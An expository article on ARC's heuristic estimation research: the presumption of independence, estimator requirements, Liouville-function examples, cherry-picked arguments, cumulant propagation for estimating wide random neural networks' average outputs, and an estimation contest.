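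On one family of circuits, the algorithm can reproduce an estimate that statisticians would get from linear regression. Take the formula

(x1 OR x2 OR x3) AND ((NOT x1) OR x2 OR x4).

If we keep the variables in place but place the NOTs at random, the average chance that the formula is true is (7/8)² = 49/64. Knowing only that x1 appears once with a NOT and once without lowers this to 48/64. Knowing only that x2 appears twice without a NOT raises it to 50/64. Knowing whether x3 or x4 has a NOT doesn't change it. The regression estimate adds these separate changes to the average, and they cancel, leaving 49/64. The true probability is 48/64, which we also get by considering x1 and x2 together.

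Adding the changes is another form of the presumption of independence, since it assumes that the variables do not interact. The estimate works fairly well on average, explaining 78 percent of the variation in the true probabilities for ten thousand random formulas with ten variables and five clauses. But it can fall below 0 or above 1. Regression minimises the average squared error, and when the true probability is 0.1, an estimate of −0.2 has the same squared error as an estimate of 0.4.

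The algorithm's weakness is that many sets of estimates may satisfy the inequalities, and it picks one more or less arbitrarily. Neyman considered choosing the centre of all the possible sets instead. For three circuits about which nothing is known, this correctly gives 1/2 each. But adding a fourth circuit that computes the AND of the three, along with the inequalities that hold for any AND, raises the estimate for each original circuit to 14/25, although the new inequalities contain no information about the original circuits. Xu had described the same fault in a maximum entropy rule, which changed its estimate of a circuit's inputs when someone attached a useless gate.

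### Why some estimates have to be impossible

A natural third requirement is that every estimate of a probability lies between 0 and 1. Neyman proved that no fast algorithm can meet all three unless P = PP, which would imply a fast way to count the solutions of any logical formula. Complexity theorists consider P = PP very unlikely.

The proof uses such an estimator to count the solutions of a formula. It starts with a formula of k clauses, each with three variables, and builds a circuit whose inputs are the variables and the placement of the NOTs. It is easy to prove that, over all inputs, the circuit outputs 1 with probability (7/8)ᵏ. Each clause also has eight easy proofs, one for each placement of its NOTs, that the circuit outputs 0 whenever the variables make that clause false. The estimator is given all 8k + 1 proofs.

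The estimates for individual inputs must average 0 over the inputs that make a given clause false in a given way. None of the estimates is negative, so each of these is 0. The estimate for every other input is at most 1. The average over all inputs must be (7/8)ᵏ, which is also the true share of inputs that give 1, so the estimate for each of the other inputs must be exactly 1. The estimator is therefore right about every input. By linearity, its estimate for any particular formula is the exact fraction of assignments that make the formula true, and multiplying by the number of assignments gives the number of solutions.

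This result shows that some impossible estimates are unavoidable for any fast estimator that keeps Neyman's other two requirements, which changes how we should judge cumulant propagation's negative estimates. Respect for proofs still allows people to correct impossible estimates one at a time, because a proof that a particular circuit's probability is at least 0 forces the estimate for that circuit to be at least 0. But a single general proof about all circuits cannot force all the estimates into range at once. Cumulant propagation falls short of this standard because it has no way to use even the individual proofs.

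### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

Neyman's two requirements leave too much freedom. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues tried to formulate a precise further requirement from the principle that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors.

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. The simplest version of the principle, iterated estimation, copies the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. For any smaller set Π′ contained in Π,

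G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example of the twenty square roots, an estimator given only the first proof outputs 90.5. Its estimate of what it will output after receiving the second proof must therefore also be 90.5, although that later output is 90. The expression that the outer G is estimating contains the second proof, but the outer G must not work through that proof, because it should use only the arguments it has been given.

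A second property, error orthogonality, says that no estimate the reasoner already has should help to predict the error. For any quantities X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Let Y be the sum of the twenty digits and X the first digit. If Π contains the proof of the first digit, the remaining error comes from the other nineteen, and the first digit does not help predict it. If Π is empty and only Π₁ contains the proof, the expression equals 8.25, the variance of a random digit. A high first digit then predicts that the estimate of 90 is too low. This is not a violation, because Π₁ is not contained in Π, so the estimate of 90 did not use that digit.

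Both properties are hard to use in a search for an estimator. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning G(Y | Π′), without improving its other estimates. Christiano and colleagues left open whether this trick would still work if the estimator also had to satisfy linearity and respect for proofs. The properties also concern G's estimates about its own code, so they do little to determine what it should output on a simple input.

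The paper's alternative, accuracy, replaces the outer G with an average over many similar problems. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X if the product of its error and X averages zero. Suppose the problems are sums 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal numbers, and an estimator always answers 3c₂. Its error, 2c₁, averages zero and is uncorrelated with the estimator's answers. But the error is correlated with c₁, so the estimator is not accurate with respect to c₁. Adding 2c₁ to each answer would remove the error. In general, an estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor exactly when adding a multiple of that predictor to its answers cannot reduce its average squared error.

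Merging arguments by linear regression automatically produces accurate estimators, but it has a drawback on each of the paper's two test problems. For expected products of normal variables, it requires computing the overlap between two arguments, which can be too hard. The authors conjecture that no fast method of merging would be accurate for this problem, though they found one that is approximately accurate when the arguments do not overlap too much. For permanents, regression produces the weighted sum, which can be negative even when the table has no negative entries. The estimator that multiplies the corrections instead is not accurate.

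ARC concluded from these two cases that accuracy is the wrong criterion for making the principle precise, but did not settle on an alternative. The permanents are evidence against this criterion for the same reason that negative estimates of squares are evidence against cumulant propagation. An estimator's errors can average zero over a collection of problems even when its answer to one of them is obviously impossible.

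For neural networks, the 2024 paper suggests treating an argument as a model of how the network's internal values are distributed. An estimate computed from an actual distribution can't give a negative average for a square. The hard part is then choosing the distribution. ARC expects that a general solution would need models rich enough to represent almost any structure in a network. The example with a fourth cumulant of 100 shows that even for a single quantity, the known facts may not determine which distribution is best.

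## A sum of which only some terms have been checked

An estimator that has only two of the six products in the permanent of a 3×3 matrix can add those two, but it must estimate the other four. The same problem arises with any long sum when someone has calculated only some of its terms. The presumption of independence then applies between the calculated terms and the rest.

### Two ways to use the same values

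In its 2026 account of its research, ARC illustrates this with the Liouville function, λ(n). λ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeated factors separately. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 has two, so λ(10) = +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ(n) over all n from 1 to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

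Suppose we work out λ for m of these numbers. Sampling picks the m numbers at random, adds their values and divides by m. ARC's mechanistic estimate adds the same values but divides by 2³⁰. It starts from two presumptions: λ is +1 about half the time, and its values at different numbers are unrelated. Each unseen value therefore has an expectation of 0, and the seen values give no reason to change that. Finding a single −1 lowers the estimated average by 1/2³⁰. (ARC prints half this amount, which is the change in the estimated share of numbers with an even number of prime factors.)

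A smaller case lets us compare both estimates with the truth. Up to 1,000, λ is +1 for 493 numbers and −1 for 507, so the values add up to −14. Suppose we use these to estimate the average up to a million:

| | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the number checked | −14 / 1,000 | −0.014 |
| Divide by the total | −14 / 1,000,000 | −0.000014 |
| Truth | −530 / 1,000,000 | −0.00053 |

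An estimate from a random sample of a thousand numbers would typically be off by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The mechanistic estimate uses the first thousand numbers, which are not a random sample, and is off by about 0.0005. Nearly all of that accuracy comes from the initial guess of 0, since the thousand checks barely move the estimate.

The same rule looks absurd when the initial guess is bad. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC considers a model with n-bit inputs for which a simple heuristic argument suggests an average output of 0. An estimator runs the model on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, or about one in ten million for n = 30. ARC believes that if the model always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why, but the estimator cannot return 1 until someone supplies that explanation.

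Each checked term changes the estimated sum by its value minus the value the reasoner expected. Christiano and colleagues give this rule for sums in general, and the estimates for the twenty square-root digits followed it too. In the model example, a starting guess of 1/2 would have made the final estimate 1/2 + 50/2ⁿ.

### Deduction and induction

Christiano and colleagues call sampling inductive and the mechanistic rule deductive. Suppose a thousand randomly chosen terms of a sum all equal 7. Someone reasoning inductively concludes that the other terms are also about 7, even if there are 2²⁵⁶ of them. Someone reasoning deductively counts only what the thousand terms add to the sum, which is negligible when so many other terms are unknown.

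An inductive reasoner should decide how far to revise an estimate based on how many terms they have already seen and whether those terms are representative. A deductive reasoner needs only the new term's value and the value they had expected.

The paper compares this to the direction of reasoning in a model of causes and effects. A circuit's definition implies general facts about the circuit, such as that two of its gates always give opposite outputs, and those facts help determine its output on each input. Deduction works forwards from the definition to the facts to the outputs. A tester who samples the circuit reasons backwards from a long run of 1s to infer that something about the circuit favors 1s, without learning what, and then expects more of them.

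Sampling therefore works equally well on a circuit that nobody can understand. If someone rewrites a circuit to hide how it works but leaves its outputs unchanged, random tests still give the same results. A person would have to undo the rewriting to find a short proof that the circuit always outputs 1.

Sampling differs from mechanistic estimation in assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones, and Christiano and colleagues argue that randomness is not the real difference. A program could choose its test inputs with a fixed formula whose results only look random. Its estimate would involve no chance but would still rest on that assumption. ARC also allows the mechanistic estimate of the Liouville average to use randomly chosen numbers. These affect only which terms the estimator examines, and the estimate still doesn't depend on any assumption about the rest. In *Competing with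 sampling*, ARC had suggested checking whether an algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling as a rough test of whether it is deductive, but warned that the test was not entirely correct. The test gives the wrong answer for the Liouville estimate.

Christiano and colleagues expect good reasoning in practice to use both directions. They concentrate on deduction because it has been formalized less and because they hope it can explain why a neural network behaves as it does.

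### When each does better

If each term is +1 or −1 and the average is near 0, sampling m terms at random estimates the average with a typical error of about 1/√m. As long as m is a small part of the total, the mechanistic estimate's error stays close to d, the distance between the initial guess and the true average. Sampling therefore becomes more accurate than the mechanistic estimate once m exceeds roughly 1/d².

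For the Liouville average up to a million, d is 0.00053, so sampling would need about 3.6 million checks to be as accurate, but there are only a million numbers to check. For the model that always outputs 1, with an initial guess of 0, sampling is more accurate from the first check.

ARC describes a case in which only some inputs are checked. A circuit takes 100 input bits, and a simple heuristic argument predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 percent. About 10,000 random inputs are enough to reveal the discrepancy. Checking them barely moves the mechanistic estimate from 50 percent, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

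To do better, the mechanistic estimator needs advice about the circuit's structure. If several gates share inputs, for example, tracking the resulting correlations could correct the estimate without any test runs. Or suppose only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit returns 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. Given the advice that the other 90 bits don't matter, the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer, even if there is no deeper reason for the 49 percent.

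Suppose the estimator has time to check only 512 of the 1,024 input combinations. It counts how many of those return 1 and assumes that half of the rest do. If the outputs are like fair coin flips, its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. The advantage is modest because there is no further structure to exploit. This is why ARC's conjecture about the accuracy of mechanistic estimates, the matching sampling principle, is only that they can equal sampling in general.

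A reasoner without the right advice should sometimes let induction overrule deduction. Christiano and colleagues imagine that twin primes stop appearing beyond some point, although the heuristic argument still predicts them at the usual rate. Under that argument, the probability of finding no twins among 5,000 consecutive primes just above 10¹⁰⁰ is less than one in a trillion. They say that if we keep finding none, at some point we should stop betting on more twins, even if nobody can explain where the argument went wrong.

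### What the Riemann hypothesis adds

The initial guess of 0 works for the Liouville function because its positive and negative values almost cancel. The presumption of independence also predicts how closely they cancel. Squaring the sum of the first N values gives N terms of the form λ(n)², each equal to 1, plus products of different values, each with an expectation of 0. The expected square is therefore N, so the sum should typically be around √N in size. For the first million values, √N is 1,000, and the actual sum is −530. For the first 2³⁰ values, √N is 32,768, which corresponds to an average of about 0.00003.

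The Riemann hypothesis implies nearly the same growth rate. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), which is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, extended to complex values of s. The sum of λ(n)/nˢ equals ζ(2s)/ζ(s), so the behavior of the Liouville sum depends on the zeros of ζ. A zero with real part β adds a wave to the sum up to N, with height growing like N^β. If the hypothesis is true, every zero has real part 1/2 apart from the well-understood ones at the negative even numbers, so each wave grows like √N. There are infinitely many waves, which makes the bound slightly weaker than √N. For any ε greater than 0, the size of the sum is eventually less than N^(1/2 + ε).

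The Riemann hypothesis was open from 1859 until November 20, 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A day later, the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

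The bound describes what happens as N grows, so it guarantees nothing about the sum at N = 2³⁰. It also leaves open whether separate values of λ are related. ARC's 2026 account, written before the proof, says in a footnote that their independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, but only the bound on the sum does. A sequence can satisfy that bound without having independent values. For example, the sum of the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on never exceeds 1, which is far below √N for large N, yet each value determines the next.

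Sarvadaman Chowla's conjecture from 1965 would exclude patterns like this. As *Dynamical generalizations of the two-point Chowla conjecture* (2026) states it, for any distinct shifts h₁, ..., hₖ, the average of

λ(n + h₁) × λ(n + h₂) × ... × λ(n + hₖ)

over the first N numbers tends to 0 as N grows. With a single shift, this means only that λ averages 0, which mathematicians have known for more than a century. With two, it means for example that λ(n) and λ(n + 1) agree about as often as they differ.

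*Improved bounds for the binary Chowla conjecture* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently proved the conjecture for two shifts, and that it remains open for three or more. Terence Tao proved a weaker version for two shifts, in which the average gives less weight to larger n. *Odd order cases of Chowla's averages over arbitrary rectangles* (Huo, Lian and Ouyang, 2026) credits Tao and Joni Teräväinen with proving the weaker version for every odd number of shifts. It is still open for every even number of shifts from four up.

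Chowla's conjecture covers only fixed shifts, and some other pairs of values are certainly related. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2n) = −λ(n). Computing λ for a number up to 2²⁹ therefore also gives λ for its double, which is still in the range, and a better estimator would use this. ARC claims only that if the values are not independent, there is an argument that someone could give the estimator as advice to correct the estimate.

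### Pólya's conjecture

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that the Liouville sum is never positive after the first term. This means that for any n from 2 onwards, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors. According to *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (2011), his evidence included a calculation of the sum up to 1,500. C. B. Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, and Minoru Tanaka later showed that it first fails at 906,150,257.

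An inductive reasoner who checked every cutoff in order would have seen the pattern hold more than 900 million times before it failed. The plain presumption of independence also does badly here, because if the values of λ were fair coin flips, the sum would have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of staying at or below zero for so long.

The default misses a systematic bias. The factor ζ(2s) in the formula for λ, which comes from the perfect squares, adds a steady term of about −0.68 × √N to the sum. At a million, this term is −685, not far from the actual sum of −530. The waves from the zeros of ζ move the sum above and below this level. Pólya's conjecture fails when they push the sum above zero, which at Tanaka's number takes a rise of more than 20,000.

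There were good reasons to expect Pólya's conjecture to fail before anyone found a counterexample. In 1942 A. E. Ingham showed that the conjecture would force the heights of the zeros to satisfy a linear relation with rational coefficients. Nobody knew of a reason for such a relation. If no such relation exists, the waves keep drifting in and out of step, and eventually enough of them peak together to overcome the lean. Presuming that the zeros were unrelated therefore led to the right conclusion, even though every case calculated so far agreed with the conjecture. Haselgrove's disproof came, in the words of the 2011 paper, "as no major surprise".

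### True arguments chosen to mislead

Christiano and colleagues show how much can go wrong when someone chooses which terms to check with a particular answer in mind, which nobody has done so far. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1. With nothing known about any of them, the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

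Proving the value of a randomly chosen term reduces the expected squared error from 3 to 2. But in six of the eight possible cases, one of the three values has the opposite sign to the sum, so someone who knows all three can make the estimate worse by proving only that value.

Longer sums allow much larger errors. Up to a million, 499,735 numbers have an even number of prime factors. If somebody gives the mechanistic estimator the values of λ for only these numbers, it will estimate the average of λ as almost +0.5, although the true average is −0.00053. An error this large takes nearly half a million correct calculations. It is far easier to distort a sampling estimate if the person choosing the numbers can pass them off as random. A thousand of these numbers would give a sampling estimate of 1 but a mechanistic estimate of only 0.001.

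For some infinite sums, there is no limit to how far selected arguments can push the estimate. Christiano and colleagues consider

X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + ...,

where s is between 1/2 and 1, and each f(x) is +1 or −1 with no apparent pattern. Take s = 2/3. If the signs are random, X has a variance of about 3.6, so it is usually within 2 or so of zero. The positive terms on their own, however, add up to infinity, and so do the negative ones. Revealing only the positive terms among the first 420, about 210 in all, raises the estimate to around 10. Revealing more can raise it to any level, and an opponent can bring it back down by revealing negative terms.

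Knowing firm limits on the answer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we replace X by 1 if it is greater than 1 and by −1 if it is less than −1, so the answer must lie between −1 and 1. After someone reveals terms that add up to −100, the unseen terms are very unlikely to make up the difference, so the estimate is close to −1. Someone else can then reveal enough positive terms to bring the total to +100, which moves the estimate close to 1. There are always more positive and negative terms to reveal, so the estimate can keep moving back and forth forever.

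### A debate that does not converge

Perhaps two opponents with equal opportunities to argue would keep each other from skewing the estimate. Christiano and colleagues test this idea by having one debater argue for a high estimate and the other for a low one. The debaters take turns, and each argument reveals one term of the sum.

The same series defeats this arrangement if the signs are lopsided. Let each f(x) be 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so that its average is still 0. The debater arguing for a high estimate reveals the terms with a 2, starting with the largest, and the opponent does the same with the terms with a −1. The 2s are rarer, so the kth of them comes at around x = 3k, while the kth −1 comes at around x = 1.5k. Even so, each 2 counts for more than the −1 that answers it. After k arguments from each side, the estimate is about

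((2 − 2ˢ)/3ˢ) × (1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + ... + 1/kˢ),

which grows without limit. For s = 2/3, the true value of X is usually within 3 of zero, but the debate gives:

| Arguments from each side | Estimate of X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 59 |

Both debaters argue as well as they can, and every argument is correct. Each argument reveals one term, so the side whose evidence comes in larger pieces wins. A judge who knew how common each value was could allow for this, but the estimator only adds up the terms it is given.

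Christiano and colleagues concede that an estimate made from untrusted arguments needs careful handling, and a careful reasoner would also ask how the arguments were selected. If an advocate looking for the strongest case for a high value produces only a weak one, that is a reason to lower the estimate. Their heuristic estimator can't reason this way because it receives arguments without information about where they came from. They still regard its output as a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, and they think it is worth working out how to respond to an argument's content, even if that is only part of the problem.

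They also suspect that the problem only affects "poorly behaved" quantities, such as series that converge only because positive and negative terms cancel. They have no definition of that class, and a quantity with provable bounds can still belong to it. For well-supported estimates, such as the number of twin primes below some limit, they want a formal argument that keeps the estimator near the right value whatever other arguments it receives. They write that this would be impossible, and the whole project of formalizing heuristic arguments would be in question, if a subtler kind of cherry-picking worked on arbitrary quantities.

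## Wide neural networks with random weights

Networks with random weights are the easiest kind for the presumption of independence because they have no learned structure for an estimator to miss. In 2026 ARC showed that the presumption can beat sampling by a large margin on such networks if they are wide and not too deep. The estimator must still account for one dependence that is always present, the relation of each neuron to itself.

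### The matching sampling principle

For years ARC had no standard for deciding when a heuristic estimate was good enough. In 2025 it adopted random sampling as the standard. As ARC states it, the matching sampling principle concerns a computation M with fixed parameters θ and two inputs, c and x. The task is to estimate, for a given c, the average output over random x. The conjecture is that every type of computation M has a mechanistic estimator G, and that for any parameters θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

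- **Time.** G takes at most a constant factor longer than 1/ε² runs of M.
- **Accuracy.** Averaged over random c, the squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of the output over x.

Averaging M over 1/ε² random inputs takes that long and has exactly that squared error. If ε = 0.01, G has to be as accurate as an average of M over 10,000 random inputs.

The input c prevents a trivial solution. If x were the only input, π could contain the average, and G could output it. With c, the average depends on c, and π is generally too short to contain the average for every value of c.

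ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. In ARC's example, if two neurons are correlated on a hundred inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not conclude from this that they are correlated on other inputs.

The principle would have surprising consequences if it were true. For example, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) write in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that somebody could then estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play a game.

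The principle is only that a good explanation exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC's "train and explain" variant therefore adds an algorithm that tracks a network's training and produces the explanation in about the time that training takes. Random networks avoid this problem because their weights serve as c and there are no other parameters, so no explanation has to be supplied to G.

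### The estimation task

Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. An MLP passes a list of n numbers through L hidden layers, where n is the network's width and L is its depth. Each layer multiplies the list by an n × n matrix of weights and then applies an activation function to each entry separately. The activation function here is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A final matrix produces the output.

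Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common way to set up a network before training. The inputs are n independent standard normal variables. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs, given the weights of one network.

Most theory about random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights. For these networks that average is 0, since every weight in the last matrix is as likely to be negative as positive. It gives no information about a particular network's average outputs over inputs, which depend on that network's weights.

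Sampling needs 1/ε² runs to bring the squared error down to about ε². Each run multiplies a vector by a few n × n matrices, which takes time proportional to n² if the depth is fixed. The total time is therefore proportional to n²/ε².

### From one layer to the next

Each neuron in the first hidden layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs. Because the inputs are independent normal variables, this sum is also exactly normal, with mean 0 and variance about 2. Applying ReLU to it gives an activation with mean 0.564 and variance 0.682. If there is only one hidden layer, the last matrix just takes a weighted sum of these activations, so the estimate is exact.

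With a second hidden layer, the estimator has to presume something. A neuron there receives a weighted sum of the first layer's activations. The simplest version of the algorithm treats those activations as uncorrelated, so it adds up their separate contributions to the variance and gets about 2 × 0.682 = 1.36. It also treats the sum as a bell curve, which is reasonable when hundreds of activations contribute to it. If the mean of that curve is μ and its standard deviation is σ, the mean after ReLU is

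μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × p(μ/σ),

where p is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The algorithm repeats these steps for each layer.

Wu and colleagues call this version mean propagation. The 2022 method of that name tracked only the means, whereas this one also tracks the average variance of a layer's activations.

More accurate versions track all cumulants up to some order K. Covariance propagation is the case K = 2, and K = 3 adds a measure of how lopsided the distributions are. The weight matrices are easy to handle because cumulants of sums follow an exact rule. The activation function is harder because the 2022 rules covered only addition and multiplication, and no finite combination of those gives ReLU.

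The solution is to write the activation function as a series of Hermite polynomials. Let t be a neuron's input minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation. The series begins with multiples of 1, t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t. If the input is normally distributed, cutting off the series at any degree gives the polynomial of that degree that approximates the activation function with the smallest average squared error.

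For two neurons whose inputs Zᵢ and Zⱼ are jointly Gaussian with covariance C, the series leads to a formula for the covariance of their activations:

Cov(φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)) = aᵢaⱼC + bᵢbⱼC²/2 + cᵢcⱼC³/6 + ...

Here φ is the activation function, and a, b and c are the coefficients of the series for each neuron. With ReLU, the coefficient a is the probability that the neuron's input is positive. For two neurons whose inputs have mean 0 and variance 2, the formula becomes

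0.25C + 0.040C² + 0.0008C⁴ + ...

The general formula for cumulants of any order is a sum over diagrams. Each diagram represents one way to link the neurons through the cumulants of their inputs. The algorithm keeps the terms that matter most at the chosen order and drops the others.

### Why most of the terms can go

For two different neurons in the first layer, the input covariance C is a sum of n products, one for each input. Each product multiplies the two neurons' weights on that input. It is typically around 2/n in size and is as likely to be negative as positive. The products mostly cancel, so their sum is typically around 2/√n, or 0.125 at width 256. Higher powers of C are much smaller, so dropping them introduces little error.

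A neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, behaves differently. It is a sum of n squared weights, which are all positive and cannot cancel. The sum stays near 2 at any width, and its higher powers are not small. The next table shows what happens if the algorithm keeps only the first term of the formula:

| | C | First term only | Exact value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different neurons, width 256 | 0.125 | 0.0313 | 0.0319 | −2% |
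| Two different neurons, width 1,024 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0158 | −1% |
| One neuron with itself, any width | 2 | 0.500 | 0.682 | −27% |

The last error affects every later layer. If the algorithm used 0.5 instead of 0.682, it would estimate the variance of the inputs to the second layer as about 1 instead of 1.36. For a second-layer neuron whose input has mean 0, it would then estimate an average activation of 0.40 instead of the correct 0.47, and widening the network would not fix this.

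Mean propagation made a similar mistake with z × z, and the fix is again to handle the repeated quantity separately. For K = 2, the algorithm computes the mean of φ(Z)² directly from the bell curve and subtracts the square of the mean of φ(Z), which gives the variance without truncating a series. It uses the one-term approximation only for pairs of different neurons. At higher orders, it expands powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. Wu and colleagues call the resulting statistics power cumulants, such as the covariance of one neuron's squared activation with another neuron's activation.

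For odd K, the algorithm also needs one number from order K + 1. When K = 1, this is the average variance. Each activation contributes very little to the variance of a sum, but the n contributions are all positive, so their total does not shrink as the network gets wider.

With both of these adjustments, the mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/n^K on wide networks, as the theory predicts. When Wu and colleagues removed them, the error stopped falling as they widened the network, and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

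### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues proved two results about the average over random weights as n grows. Both assume polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of hidden layers. In both, ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some power of 1/n.

- The basic algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling.
- If ε² is at most of order 1/n², a factorised version achieves it in time of order n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling.

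The time limits follow from how long each order takes to compute. There are about n^K cumulants of order K, and passing them through a weight matrix takes time proportional to n^(K+1). The resulting squared error is of order 1/n^K. At width 256, covariance propagation takes about as long as a few hundred runs of the network, and its squared error is of order 1/65,536, up to a factor that depends on the depth. Using those runs to sample the network instead would give a larger squared error, of a few thousandths.

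The theorem for the basic algorithm guarantees less than this example suggests because K must be a whole number. Getting an error slightly below what K = 2 can achieve requires the full computation for K = 3, and in that worst case the advantage over sampling disappears.

A network of width n = 1,024 has about a billion third-order cumulants per layer, too many to handle comfortably. They arise because each ReLU layer adds some departure from the bell curve, which the later weight matrices carry forward. The factorised version of the algorithm stores each layer's contribution as a few matrices, most of them n × n, instead of writing out the full table. This reduces the computation by a factor of n for K = 3 and above without changing the estimate. However, the computation now grows with the square of the depth, because every layer has to carry forward the contributions of all the earlier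 ones.

The theorems apply to polynomial activation functions, so they do not cover the ReLU networks in the paper's main experiments. Wu and colleagues think they could extend the proofs to general activation functions with more work. The guarantees are also about the average over random networks, and the estimate could be much worse for an unlucky draw of the weights.

### Experiments against sampling

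The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers, with K between 1 and 4. Wu and colleagues ran the networks on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs to find the true averages. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions or multiplications, and divided each squared error by the variance of the output. On this scale, sampling N inputs gives an error of 1/N.

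On networks with width 256 and four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling at computing budgets that spanned seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the FLOPs. The advantage depended heavily on depth:

| Hidden layers (width 256) | Factorised algorithms compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
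| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

They also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Networks with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave results similar to those for ReLU. The advantage over sampling was even greater for very rare events.

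Sampling works better when a network is narrow or deep. In narrow networks the covariances between neurons are not small, so the dropped terms matter, and raising K can even make the estimate worse. In deep networks, errors build up from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where the constant depends only on K, and their measurements roughly fit this. Sampling error does not grow with depth. Wu and colleagues believe that some mechanistic algorithm could match this, but they have not found one.

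Sampling also often does better on actual running time. ARC explains that it did not seriously try to optimise its code for hardware. Most of the FLOPs are in matrix multiplications, which computers do very quickly, but the few others take up most of the running time.

The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so it can also be used to train a network. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by adjusting its weights to reduce the estimated difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest this may be because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, and the smaller network's weights were no longer random once training began.

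### A contest on deeper networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thought that other people could improve on its algorithms, especially for deep networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, it invited them to try in a contest run with the competition platform AIcrowd. Contestants wrote programs that estimated the average activations in the last layer of random ReLU networks. They could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. According to AIcrowd, a program's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the FLOP budget it used, or by a fixed minimum share if it used less than that, and lower scores are better.

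AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised the depth of the networks from 8 layers in the warm-up to 32 and kept the width at 256. Sampling did better than mechanistic estimation at this depth, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods had tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase so that cumulant propagation would be more competitive.

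The conjectured error of (L/n)^K shows how much this change matters. The budgets in both phases allow about 65,000 runs of the network, so plain sampling has a squared error of about 1/65,000 of the output variance in each:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Error of plain sampling | 1/65,000 | 1/65,000 |
| (L/n)³, for cumulants up to order 3 | 1/512 | 1/262,144 |

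The conjecture leaves out a constant factor, so the last row is only a rough guide to the actual errors. Still, the value in that row falls by a factor of 512 between the phases, while the error from sampling stays the same.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the published methods, describes how the successful samplers worked. Several of them replaced random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 directions, arranged in opposite pairs and spread very evenly. One team calculated that this set has about a third less expected squared error than the same number of random directions in opposite pairs. It also proved that, in an idealised model of infinitely wide networks, no other fixed set of that size with non-negative weights can do more than 0.024 percent better. The samplers also skipped neurons that almost never switched on, which saved computation.

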